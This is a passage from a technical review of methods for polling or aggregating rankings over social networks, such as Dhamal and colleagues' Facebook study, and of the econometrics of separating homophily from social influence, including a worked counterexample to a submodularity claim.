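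However, the random benchmark also picked the type of question at random. A full ranking cost 4.7 cents, so the budget paid for 19 of them. D-optimality almost always selected full rankings, so it selected nearly all of the 20 people. Most of its saving therefore probably came from the choice of questions rather than the choice of people.

### Rankings from 844 Facebook users

In *Modeling Spread of Preferences in Social Networks for Sampling-based Preference Aggregation*, Dhamal, Vallam and Narahari (2017) choose respondents by their friendships. They built a Facebook app that asked users to rank five alternatives on each of eight topics and recorded which users were friends. They dropped users who answered fewer than six topics or were outside the main connected network, which left 844 people and 6,129 friendships.

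Four topics were personal: places to hang out, chat apps, activities on Facebook and lifestyles. The other four, which the paper calls social, were websites, priorities for government spending, serious crimes and national leaders.

The mean normalized Kendall tau distance was 0.24 between friends and 0.37 between other people. Five alternatives make ten pairs, so friends disagreed on an average of 2.4 pairs and other people on 3.7, whereas random rankings would disagree on 5. People who are not friends therefore show half as much agreement beyond chance as friends do. Even so, the ratio of the two distances implies a correlation of roughly 0.35 between friends' votes on a pair, far more than the 0.06 between neighbours in the city and rural example.

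The participants were not typical of any electorate. Almost 90 percent lived in India, two thirds were men, and four fifths were between 19 and 28. They earned points towards prizes by recruiting friends, and Dhamal and colleagues think participants mostly invited close friends. Ties in this network may therefore be more informative about preferences than typical Facebook ties.

### Spreading rankings along ties

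To select respondents, Dhamal and colleagues first modeled how rankings vary across the network. For each pair of friends, they fitted a bell-shaped distribution to the distances between the two friends' rankings on the topics both had ranked. These distributions are rough because each pair had at most eight such topics.

To simulate a topic, the program first gives a random ranking to one randomly chosen person. It then works outwards along the network ties, giving a ranking to one person at a time. The main models differ in how they use the rankings that the person's friends already have.

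- *Independent conditioning* uses all of these friends. For each friend, it takes the probability of the distance between the friend's ranking and a candidate ranking, and divides it by the number of rankings at that distance. It multiplies the results over the friends to get the candidate's relative probability.
- *Sampling* picks one friend, draws a distance from that pair's distribution, and picks at random among the rankings at that distance.
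- *Copying* gives her the ranking of her most similar friend. To avoid giving everyone the same ranking, it starts from a small group instead of one person.
- A fourth model ignores the network and gives everyone a random ranking.

Suppose there are three alternatives, and two friends disagree about 0, 1, 2 or 3 pairs with probabilities 0.5, 0.3, 0.15 and 0.05. If a woman has one friend with the ranking abc and another with bac, independent conditioning gives her each of these rankings with probability 0.42. Sampling gives each a probability of only 0.33, because it uses only one friend's ranking and so doesn't account for both friends putting c last.

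Dhamal and colleagues simulated 10,000 topics with each model. For each pair of people, they used a chi-square test to compare the simulated distances with the distribution fitted to the pair's real distances.

| Model | Share of pairs that failed the test |
|---|---|
| Independent conditioning | 0.001 |
| Sampling | 0.02 |
| Copying | 0.96 |
| Ignoring the network | 0.99 |

About 98 percent of all pairs are not friends, so this mainly tests whether the distances between friends can explain the distances between everyone else. That is sensible, but the results are hard to interpret. The test had a significance level of 5 percent, so even a correct model should fail for about 5 percent of pairs. Failure rates far below that suggest that the test, as applied, was too lenient to detect moderate errors.

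The last row is also weaker evidence for the network than it seems. Random rankings have a mean distance of 0.5, but the rankings of real people who are not friends average only 0.37, because some alternatives are popular with almost everyone. A Plackett-Luce or Mallows model with independent voters could reproduce that popularity without any network ties, so it would have been a fairer benchmark.

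Independent conditioning was very slow, so Dhamal and colleagues used sampling to generate rankings. To estimate the mean distance between people who are not friends, they used a faster method that follows chains of friends. If two people are each at a distance of 0.2 from a mutual friend, their estimated distance from each other is 0.32. This is less than 0.4, the sum of the two distances, because both people may differ from the friend on the same pair of alternatives, in which case they agree with each other. The method repeats this calculation along longer chains and keeps the shortest distance it finds.

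### Picking representatives

The analyst picks k people whose rankings can represent everyone's, assigns each voter to the closest representative, and weights each representative's ranking by the number of voters she represents. The analyst then applies a voting rule such as Borda or Kemeny to the weighted rankings. The error is the normalized Kendall tau distance between the result and the collective ranking the whole population would produce.

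Finding the best set of representatives is NP-hard under either of Dhamal and colleagues' measures, so their algorithms add one person at a time. The similarity of two people is one minus their mean distance. *Greedy-sum* adds the person who most increases the total similarity between voters and their representatives. *Greedy-min* adds the person who most increases the lowest such similarity, to avoid leaving anyone badly represented. For comparison, they also tried random polling and picking the people with the most friends, in both cases with equal weights.

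On simulated topics, Greedy-sum did very well, although adding a representative sometimes increased its error. Picking the people with the most friends also did well and took very little computation. Greedy-min beat random polling when there were few representatives, but its advantage shrank as representatives were added. An algorithm that directly minimized the expected error was the most accurate, but it took days to run even for plurality.

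When personal and social topics were analysed separately, selecting people through the network gave clearly better results than random polling on personal topics. On social topics, random polling did very well once the sample was reasonably large. The mean distance between two people's preferences was 0.30 on social topics, compared with 0.40 on personal ones, so almost any group of respondents is fairly representative on social topics. Dhamal and colleagues suggest that the news and other shared sources make people's views on these topics more alike.

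An earlier survey supports the same conclusion. For *Scalable Preference Aggregation in Social Networks*, Dhamal and Narahari (2013) collected rankings from 26 people with 80 ties between them. They fitted a formula that predicts the distance between two friends' rankings from how many well-connected friends they have in common. On personal topics, the predicted distance is 0.44 for two friends with no mutual friends and 0.28 for two members of a clique of ten. On social topics, it only falls from 0.30 to 0.28, so knowing the network helps little in predicting rankings.

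The 2013 survey also included a comparison that the later paper lacks. Dhamal and Narahari picked representatives at random but weighted each one by the number of people they represented. This method consistently beat ordinary random polling, and with larger samples it did as well as Greedy-min. So part of the network's benefit comes from weighting the answers, not from choosing whom to ask.

The main weakness of the Facebook tests is that the rankings were simulated. Dhamal and colleagues generated them with their own sampling model, in which similarity spreads only along ties, and then tested algorithms that rely on the same ties. The results therefore show only that the algorithms work if the model is right. It would have been more convincing to estimate the similarities from some of the real topics and predict the collective ranking on the others.

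The contrast between personal and social topics could also be due to the particular questions, since there were only four topics of each kind. Favourite websites, for example, count as a social topic and favourite chat apps as a personal one. Dhamal and colleagues report the contrast with low confidence.

The method also poses a practical difficulty because it requires knowing how similar each pair of friends is. Dhamal and colleagues learned this by collecting rankings from everyone. This is reasonable for a company that surveys the same customers repeatedly, but a first-time pollster would have to infer similarity from something else, such as how often friends interact or how many friends they share.

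### The guarantee for Greedy-min

Dhamal and colleagues give a theorem that limits the error of Greedy-min for voting rules with a property they call *expected weak insensitivity*. Under such a rule, if no voter's ranking changes by more than some distance on average, neither does the collective ranking. Replacing a voter's ranking with her representative's changes it by the mean distance between the two, so the error cannot exceed the largest of these mean distances.

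In the simulations, only dictatorship, which always returns one particular voter's ranking, met this condition in every run. Plurality met it in 95 percent of runs, Borda in 92, Kemeny in 85 and veto in 69.

The theorem also requires Greedy-min to find a good set of representatives. A classic result guarantees that greedily adding one element at a time achieves at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63 percent, of the best possible value if the objective never decreases as the set grows and is *submodular*. Submodular means that adding a person to a set never raises the objective by more than adding her to a smaller set inside it. The paper's appendix proves this property for total similarity and states that the proof for the lowest similarity is analogous. The 2013 paper makes the same claim without a full proof.

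The claim is false for the lowest similarity. Take three voters, any two of whom have a similarity of 0.5.

| Chosen voters | Lowest similarity | Gain from adding the third voter |
|---|---|---|
| First | 0.5 | 0 |
| First and second | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Adding the third voter to the first alone gains nothing, because the second still has a similarity of only 0.5 to her representative. Adding the third to the other two raises the lowest similarity from 0.5 to 1. The gain is larger for the larger set, so the minimum similarity is not submodular. The proof works for the total because each voter's gain shrinks as the set grows, so the sum does too. The minimum depends only on the worst-represented voters, and it may not rise until the last of them has a better representative.

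The guarantee can also fail. Suppose that two voters submit abc, two bca and two cab, and we can choose three representatives. Any two of these rankings are 2/3 apart, so their similarity is 1/3. Choosing one voter from each group gives a minimum similarity of 1, and any other choice gives at most 1/3. Greedy-min might begin with an abc voter. No second choice raises the minimum, because at least one group still has no representative, so the algorithm has to break a tie. If it picks the other abc voter, the third choice cannot cover both remaining groups, and the minimum stays at 1/3, well below 63 percent of the best value.

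The theorem's limit on the error, 1 − 0.63 = 0.37, fails in the same example. Under dictatorship, the error is 2/3 if the dictator belongs to the group without a representative.

This does not affect the experiments or the proof for Greedy-sum. However, a high total similarity can still leave some voters poorly represented. An analyst who wants a guarantee for the worst-represented voter can start with anyone and repeatedly add the person farthest from those already chosen. Teofilo Gonzalez proved in 1985 that this method keeps the largest distance from any voter to the nearest chosen voter within twice the smallest possible, provided that distances satisfy the triangle inequality, as mean Kendall tau distances do. In the example, the method picks one voter from each group.

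### What a person's ties reveal

Dhamal and colleagues derive the rankings from the network, whereas *Group Decision Making and Preference Learning on Social Networks* (Salehi-Abari, 2016) models friendships as depending on the rankings. In this model, voters draw their rankings independently from a Mallows distribution, and the probability that two voters become friends falls as the distance between their rankings grows. An analyst who sees the network can then use the ties to infer rankings that voters have not submitted.

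The model may also explain why people with many friends made good representatives. Salehi-Abari proved that voters with the central ranking have the most friends on average. Suppose the central ranking is abc, φ is 1/2, and two voters who disagree about d pairs become friends with probability 0.7/(1 + d)². A voter with the ranking abc is then friends with about 35 percent of the other voters, compared with about 11 percent for a voter with the ranking cba.

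Polling people in proportion to their number of friends is useful for finding the central ranking but misleading about how many people hold it. In the example, 38 percent of voters have the ranking abc, but such a poll would give a figure of 51 percent.

Salehi-Abari tested the model on real ties between 272 users of Flixster, a film-rating website. He derived each user's ranking of four genres from the films they had rated, then hid about half of the rankings. The ties were informative about which genres users watched most but not about which they rated highest. When he ranked genres by how many films of each kind a user had watched, the predicted rankings had a mean distance of 0.24 from the true ones, and using the ties led to better group decisions than a Mallows model without them. When he ranked genres by the user's average rating, the mean distance was 0.42 and the ties did not improve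 decisions.

Pollsters can also use ties without mapping the network by asking people about their friends. *What Do Your Friends Think?* (2018) proposes asking a random sample of people to estimate a candidate's share of the vote, on the theory that they will base their answers on the people they know. If 100 respondents each report on ten different friends, the poll covers 1,000 votes. If the votes of any two friends of the same respondent have a correlation of 0.35, these are worth about 240 independent votes, compared with 100 if respondents reported only their own.

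Such polls can go wrong because popular people appear in many respondents' answers and supporters of the same candidate cluster together. *Network topology effects on the social circle polls* (2025) measures how much polarization in the network can make these polls less accurate than ordinary ones. It also uses an estimate of the polarization to build an estimator that outperforms both kinds of poll. Both papers study vote shares, so neither shows how well people can report their friends' complete rankings.

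### Attributes against ties

None of these works tests attribute-based and network-based selection on the same people. Zhao and colleagues did not use a network, and Salehi-Abari's benchmarks did not include voter attributes. Dhamal and Narahari described random utility models as complementary to their own approach, and the 2017 paper left combining attributes and network ties for future work.

The closest evidence concerns what predicts votes. Dhamal and colleagues cite a 1976 study by Paul Burstein, which found that social networks affected Israeli voters' choice of party more than class or ethnicity did. They also cite a Dutch study from 2000 with a similar result for religion, education and social status. But network ties can predict votes well without being useful for choosing which voters to ask. They help only if the analyst can observe them and knows how similar friends are, while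 age or place of residence is often on record before the first interview.

The two methods also suit different tasks. The attribute-based method chooses each respondent based on earlier answers, and its fitted model can predict the rankings of people outside the original population. The network-based method chooses all respondents in advance and is designed only to reproduce the collective ranking of the people in the network.

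The Facebook data would allow a direct comparison, because they include most participants' age, gender and location as well as their ties. An analyst could estimate both models from some of the topics, use each to choose the same number of respondents, and see which group's ranking is closer to the full population's on the remaining topics. The comparison should also include a random sample weighted by age, gender and location, since it is easy to draw and needs neither a utility model nor friendship data.

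## Separating shared attributes from social influence

Dhamal and colleagues point out that much evidence shows voters' preferences are correlated with their social networks. The correlation alone does not show whether connected voters share attributes (recorded or not), share an environment, or influence one another.

*Homophily and Contagion Are Generically Confounded in Observational Social Network Studies* (Shalizi and Thomas, 2010) illustrates the problem with two friends, Ian and Joey. If Joey jumps off a bridge, Ian might jump too because Joey's example inspires him, because they became friends through a shared love of thrills, or because the bridge is collapsing. Restraining Joey would help to keep Ian on the bridge only in the first case. Likewise, a campaign that wins over one voter gains some of her friends only if friends influence one another. An analyst who only wants to predict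 a missing ranking from friends' rankings doesn't need to know why friends' rankings are similar.

### Utilities that depend on neighbours' utilities

A random utility model can include both attributes and influence. For each alternative, let u be the list of all voters' utilities, with

u = ρWu + v + ε.

Row i of the matrix W contains the weights that voter i gives her neighbours, and these weights add up to one. The number ρ, between 0 and 1, is the strength of influence. The list v contains the part of each voter's utility that comes from her own attributes. In a GRUM, this part is δⱼ + xᵢBzⱼ. The noise ε is independent across voters.

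Since u appears on both sides, we have to solve for it:

u = (I − ρW)⁻¹(v + ε) = (v + ε) + ρW(v + ε) + ρ²W²(v + ε) + …

A voter's utility therefore contains her own attributes and noise, a smaller share of her neighbours', a still smaller share of their neighbours', and so on. Connected voters' utilities share some noise terms, so they are correlated even though the noise terms are independent, and the probability of a profile is no longer the product of the probabilities of each voter's ranking. Although normal noise stays normal when it is summed with these weights, Gumbel noise does not stay Gumbel, so even a single voter's ranking no longer follows the Plackett-Luce formula.

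Suppose two voters are each other's only neighbour and ρ is 0.5. The first voter's utility is then 4/3 of her own v + ε plus 2/3 of the other's. If the noise has variance 1, each utility has variance 16/9 + 4/9 = 20/9, and their covariance is 16/9. The general formula for the correlation is 2ρ/(1 + ρ²), which is 0.8 here. With normal noise and two alternatives of equal mean utility, the voters agree with probability 1/2 + arcsin(0.8)/π, or 79.5 percent.

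A model without influence can produce the same distribution of rankings. If both voters receive a shared shock with variance 16/9 and each also receives a private shock with variance 4/9, their utilities again have variance 20/9 and correlation 0.8. Every pair of rankings therefore has the same probability as before, for any number of alternatives. The shared shock could be an unrecorded attribute or a common environment. Mixtures of influence and shared shocks can also produce these probabilities, so we could not determine which model is right even with rankings from a million such pairs.

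The models make different predictions about what happens if someone changes one voter's mind. Suppose a leaflet reaches only the first voter and raises her chance of ranking *a* first from 50 to 81 percent.

| Influence ρ | Correlation of the voters' noise | Agreement before the leaflet | Second voter's chance of ranking a first, after the leaflet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 79.5% | 67% |
| 0.2 | 0.6 | 79.5% | 57% |
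| 0 | 0.8 | 79.5% | 50% |

### The reflection problem

The economist Charles Manski studied a version in which each member of a group, such as a town or a school, responds to the group's average. According to *The State of Applied Econometrics* (2016), he distinguished three reasons why members behave alike. An *endogenous effect* is a response to what the others do. A *contextual effect* is a response to their attributes. *Correlated effects* come from shared circumstances or traits, without any influence. For example, a student may be more likely to drop out of school because her classmates are dropping out, or because they come from poor families, whether or not they drop out themselves.

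Suppose voter i in a large town has utility

uᵢ = ρū + βxᵢ + γx̄ + εᵢ

for some alternative, where ū and x̄ are the town's averages. Averaging both sides gives ū = (β + γ)x̄/(1 − ρ). If we substitute this back, we get

uᵢ = βxᵢ + [(ρβ + γ)/(1 − ρ)]x̄ + εᵢ.

The data can identify β and the coefficient on x̄, but this gives only one equation for two unknowns, ρ and γ. If β is 1, for example, the coefficient on x̄ is 1 both when ρ = 0.5 and γ = 0 and when ρ = 0 and γ = 1. Yet a message that directly raises everyone's utility by 1 raises the average by 2 in the first case, because people also respond to one another, and by 1 in the second.

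Manski called this the *reflection problem*, because the group's average is a coarse reflection of the behaviour it is supposed to explain. *Identification of Endogenous Social Effects* (Manski, 1991) showed that the problem can persist even without contextual or correlated effects. If every town has the same average x, the influence of ū cannot be distinguished from the constant. If everyone within a town has the same x, the data show only β/(1 − ρ). Therefore, x must vary within towns, and its average must differ between them.

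The analyst also has to know which groups people compare themselves with. In Manski's example, a researcher observes students' achievement, ability and ethnicity. If she assumes that students compare themselves with others of the same ability and ethnicity, the data fit the hypothesis that each student mirrors her group and ability has no direct effect. If she assumes that the groups are ethnic and that both attributes affect achievement directly, the same data fit the hypothesis that there is no social influence.

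### Homophily and influence

Shalizi and Thomas showed that knowing individual friendships and the order of events is not enough to separate influence from shared attributes when an unrecorded trait affects both who becomes friends and what they choose. Suppose Joey changed his mind in March and his friend Ian did in April. Ian cannot have influenced Joey's change, but Joey may not have influenced Ian's either. Joey's earlier choice is evidence about his own trait and, since friends tend to have similar traits, about Ian's trait and later choice too. Joey's past choice therefore predicts Ian's next one even without influence. Controlling for Ian's own past choice does not generally remove the connection, because that choice reveals his trait only imperfectly.

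Nicholas Christakis and James Fowler proposed a test based on one-sided friendships. If Ian names Joey as a friend but Joey does not name Ian, influence should run mainly from Joey to Ian, whereas a shared environment should affect both alike. Shalizi and Thomas simulated 5,000 networks of 400 people with no influence. A hidden trait affected each person's outcomes over time, and people preferred to name friends whose trait was near the middle of the range. The estimated effect was larger in the supposed direction of influence than in the other direction in about 77 percent of the simulations, compared with the roughly 50 percent expected without bias.

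Social influence can also be mistaken for an attribute effect, which matters for any GRUM. In another simulation, each person had one of two fixed traits and made an initial choice by tossing a coin. People with the same trait were more likely to be friends. At each step, a randomly chosen person almost always copied a random friend's choice. After 3,000 steps, one choice had become common among people with one trait, although the trait had no direct effect on anyone's choice. In one run, a regression of choices on traits gave a significant negative coefficient at some times and a significant positive one at others, so an analyst with data from only one of those times could have reported an attribute effect.

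Influence can also magnify a real attribute effect. In the pair with ρ = 0.5, let x be 1 for a city voter and −1 for a rural voter. The attribute term in a city voter's utility is (4/3 + 2/3)Bz = 2Bz if her friend also lives in the city, but (4/3 − 2/3)Bz = (2/3)Bz if the friend is rural. The attribute seems to matter three times as much in the first case, although the city voter's private preferences are the same in both. A GRUM that ignores ties would average over the two cases, so its estimate of B would depend on how segregated friendships are.

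The confounding disappears if the analyst records all the traits that affect choices or all those that affect friendships. Shalizi and Thomas describe a study by Sinan Aral and coauthors that matched users of an instant messaging service on 46 attributes before comparing those with and without friends who had adopted a new product. Any unrecorded trait that affected both friendship and adoption would still look like influence. According to *Challenges to estimating contagion effects from observational data* (2017), available network data are very unlikely to contain enough attributes, and friends often also share an environment.

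Shalizi and Thomas also suggest a test that ignores who is friends with whom. The analyst repeatedly splits everyone into two random halves and checks whether the past choices of one half help to predict the current choices of the other. Selecting pairs of friends makes their hidden traits informative about each other, and splitting people at random avoids this. But the test may have very little power, and it assumes no common shocks.

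### Randomized messages and friends of friends

Choosing at random who receives a message makes exposure independent of traits and environment. In 2008, the political scientist David Nickerson published such an experiment on households with two registered voters. Canvassers either urged the person who answered the door to vote or talked about recycling. He estimated that 60 percent of the effect on that person's turnout passed to the other voter. In the model above, the second voter's utility moves ρ times as far as the first's, so this would correspond to a ρ of roughly 0.6.

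However, the experiment measured turnout, not rankings, and it does not solve the reflection problem. The person who answered the door may have repeated the canvasser's arguments to the other voter, who could have been persuaded by them even if the first person was not. In a pair, the second voter's response could be 60 percent as large as the first's because ρ = 0.6, or because the message had a contextual effect and ρ = 0.

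A third voter can help distinguish the effect of friends' opinions from the effect of the messages they receive. Suppose the first and third voters are both friends with the second but not with each other, the second weights them equally, and ρ is 0.5. A message that directly raises the first voter's utility by 1 raises the three voters' utilities by 7/6, 1/3 and 1/6. If people responded only to their friends' messages, not their friends' opinions, the third voter's utility would not change. Yann Bramoullé and coauthors developed this approach in 2009, using the attributes of friends' friends to estimate endogenous effects.

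Recent work finds this method less reliable than it seems. In the example, the third voter's response is only a seventh of the first's. *Weak Identification in Peer Effects Estimation* (2025) finds that the evidence can weaken as networks grow denser. In a dense network, most friends of friends are also friends, and averages over many friends differ little between people. *Empirical Challenges with Peers-of-Peers Instruments in the Linear-In-Means Model* (2026) connects the problem to the shape of the network and concludes that the method is not a general solution. An unrecorded friendship between the first and third voters would also make a contextual effect look endogenous.

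*Who Matters to Whom?* (2026) relaxes the assumption that only the average behaviour of peers matters. It allows a person's response to be nonlinear and gives some peers more weight than others according to their behaviour. It still requires a source of variation that affects a person only through her peers.

The analyst may not need to know every weight in W. *Identification of Social Interactions* (Blume, Brock and colleagues, 2010) includes a theorem for weights that decline exponentially with distance in the network. The analyst then has to estimate their rate of decline instead of a separate weight for every pair.

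### Responding to other people's choices

In the equations above, voters respond to their neighbours' utilities, which they cannot see directly. Brock and Durlauf (2001), in *Discrete Choice with Social Interactions I*, instead let people respond to the choices they expect others to make. Suppose that a and b are equally attractive in themselves, voters expect a's share of the vote to exceed b's by m, and each voter's mean utility for a exceeds that for b by Jm. With Gumbel noise, each voter chooses a with probability 1/(1 + e^(−Jm)). In equilibrium, these probabilities must produce the m that voters expected.

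If J is at most 2, the only equilibrium is an even split. If J is 3, there are two more equilibria, one in which 93 percent vote for a and one in which 93 percent vote for b. Two towns with identical voters could therefore vote in opposite ways, and an analyst who assumed independence might invent an attribute to explain the difference.

Choice probabilities also make the reflection problem easier. The town's average utility was a linear function of x̄, so endogenous and contextual effects could not be separated. A vote share cannot be linear over the whole range of x̄, because it has to stay between 0 and 1. This nonlinearity can separate the two effects if attributes vary enough between towns. Brock and Durlauf extended the approach to more than two alternatives in *Multinomial Choice with Social Interactions* and again gave conditions under which the parameters are identifiable.

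The approach assumes a particular shape for the noise and no unrecorded differences between towns. Blume and colleagues include a theorem that the binary model is not identifiable if each town has an arbitrary unobserved effect. They also discuss weaker conclusions from "pattern reversals", where one town's attributes favour an alternative more than another town's do, but fewer of its people choose it. If the unobserved effects do not counteract the recorded attributes, such a reversal suggests that the towns are in different equilibria, which requires social influence.

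### Changing what one person can choose

Changing the options available to one person can reveal whether that person influences another. In a 2022 talk, Chambers, Masatlioglu and Turansick compared two situations in which two people both choose the first option with probability 0.4, both choose the second with probability 0.4, and otherwise choose differently. In one, they act on correlated private signals about the state of the world. In the other, they choose between public and private schools and care about each other's choice. When the second person is left with only one option, the first person's probability of choosing that option remains 0.5 with private signals but rises to 0.7 in the school example.

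*Correlated choice* (2024) uses the term *marginality* for the condition that one person's choice probabilities do not depend on the other's choice set. Marginality must hold if each person's choices depend only on her own set and a shared hidden factor. A violation is therefore evidence of influence, or at least of a direct connection between the two people's choices.

The converse is false. In their counterexample, the first person chooses from {w, x} or {y, z} and the second from {a, b} or {c, d}. Each cell of the table shows two outcomes, each of which occurs half the time.

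| First person's set | Second person has {a, b} | Second person has {c, d} |
|---|---|---|
| {w, x} | w and a, or x and b | w and c, or x and d |
| {y, z} | y and a, or z and b | y and d, or z and c |

Each person chooses each available option half the time, whatever the other person's set, so marginality holds. If a hidden factor fixed in advance what each person would choose from each set, then whenever the first person would choose y, the second would choose a. In those cases the first would also choose w from their other set, so the second would choose c from theirs. But the last cell pairs y with d, so no shared factor can explain the data.

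If the two people's choices are fixed in advance, they can match at most three of the table's four cells. So if a shared factor explains the choices, the probabilities of matching the four cells add up to at most 3. Here they add up to 4, which violates this inequality. *Entangled vs. Separable Choice* (2024) gives a finite system of inequalities that describes exactly which joint choices a shared factor can explain.

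Chambers and his coauthors proved that if the choices of at least one person determine her distribution over rankings, marginality needs only one further condition, that certain combinations of choice probabilities are not negative. These combinations would be the probabilities of sets of ranking pairs. A person's choices determine her distribution if she chooses from at most three alternatives. The counterexample needs four alternatives for each person, and it uses the same ambiguity as Fishburn's two populations.

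They also studied a version of Luce's model that gives a weight to every pair of choices. In this model, marginality holds only if the two people choose independently. An analyst who fits it to friends' correlated choices therefore rules out a shared hidden factor before looking at the data.

The test detects only influence that works through choices, so it cannot detect the influence in the model u = ρWu + v + ε, which works through utilities. Removing an alternative from one voter's list changes what she can choose but not her utilities, so her neighbour's choices stay the same even if ρ is large. Complete rankings of a fixed list do not allow the test, even though they identify an individual's preferences better than choices do.

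### Following choices over time

A long record of the same people's choices can show who responds to whom. Kashaev and Lazzati (2019), in *Peer Effects in Random Consideration Sets*, assume that friends affect which alternatives a person notices, not how much she likes them. At random times, one person reconsiders her choice. She notices each alternative with a probability that rises with the number of friends who currently choose it, then picks her favorite of those she noticed. If she notices none, she takes a default option.

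Suppose a person prefers a to b and b to c, and notices each option with probability 0.4, or 0.8 if her one friend has chosen it. She chooses b if she notices b but not a.

| Friend's current choice | Her probability of choosing b |
|---|---|
| Default | 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24 |
| a | 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.08 |
| b | 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48 |
| c | 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24 |

Her probability of choosing b changes when her friend switches from the default to a, but not when the friend switches to c, which shows that she ranks a above b and b above c. Someone whose switches never change any of her probabilities is not her friend. Kashaev and Lazzati proved that a sufficiently long sequence of choices reveals everyone's preferences, friends and probabilities of noticing each alternative, even if the list of alternatives and people's attributes never change. Under a mild extra condition, observing the choices at fixed intervals,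 such as every Monday, is enough.

The table can also be used to distinguish this kind of influence from influence on preferences. If a friend's choice of c made c more attractive, as in models like Brock and Durlauf's, the probability of choosing b would fall. Kashaev and Lazzati's formula implies this fall, because c's larger weight appears only in the denominator, although they write that the probability would rise.

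This approach compares each person with herself over time, so fixed traits that made two people friends do not look like influence. A scandal that changes several people's preferences for a few weeks could still look like influence. Repeated observations do not always solve the reflection problem either. *Identification of Peer Effects using Panel Data* (2021) finds that when everyone in a group responds to the group's average, endogenous and contextual effects cannot be separated without further restrictions.

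Fish, Huang and Reyzin, in *Recovering Social Networks by Observing Votes*, ask whether repeated votes alone can reveal a hidden network. In Conitzer's model of independent conversations, two people's votes are correlated only if they talk to each other. If conversations are equally likely to favour either side, an analyst can find the network by checking which pairs of voters have correlated votes. A number of votes proportional to n² ln n is enough to guarantee success, where n is the number of voters. For 100 senators, n² ln n is about 46,000, before multiplying by a constant. If conversations favour one side, telling some networks apart takes exponentially many votes, because nearly everyone votes the same way.

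A small change to the model makes exact recovery impossible. If each person votes with the majority of her neighbours' initial opinions, two voters are correlated when they share a neighbour, whether or not they know each other. Two people who simply adopt each other's initial opinion vote randomly and independently, just as two strangers would. When Fish and colleagues applied both models to US Senate votes, the resulting networks could differ considerably. Their method also attributes all correlation to ties, so it would infer a tie between two senators who vote alike because they belong to the same party.

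### Caring about a friend's satisfaction

In another interpretation of the equation u = ρWu + v + ε, friends do not change one another's tastes. *Empathetic Social Choice on Social Networks*, by Salehi-Abari and Boutilier, assumes that people get utility from their own intrinsic preferences and from their neighbours' satisfaction with the group's decision. Someone who dislikes sushi might still be happy with a sushi restaurant if her friends love it. Salehi-Abari's other model reverses the direction of causation, so that similar rankings make friendship more likely.

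*Empathetic Decision Making in Social Networks* (2019) shows that a group decision with empathy becomes a weighted version of ordinary preference aggregation. In the chain of three voters with ρ = 0.5, a unit of intrinsic utility for the middle voter adds 8/3 to the total, while a unit for either of the others adds 5/3. To maximize total utility, the group should therefore give the middle voter's intrinsic preferences 1.6 times as much weight as those of either other voter.

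These weights are appropriate only if voters rank by their intrinsic preferences. If voters have already taken their friends' satisfaction into account, their ballots reflect u instead of v, and applying the weights would count empathy twice. The organizer cannot tell from the rankings which kind of preference voters reported, so the organizer has to decide which kind to ask for and state it on the ballot.
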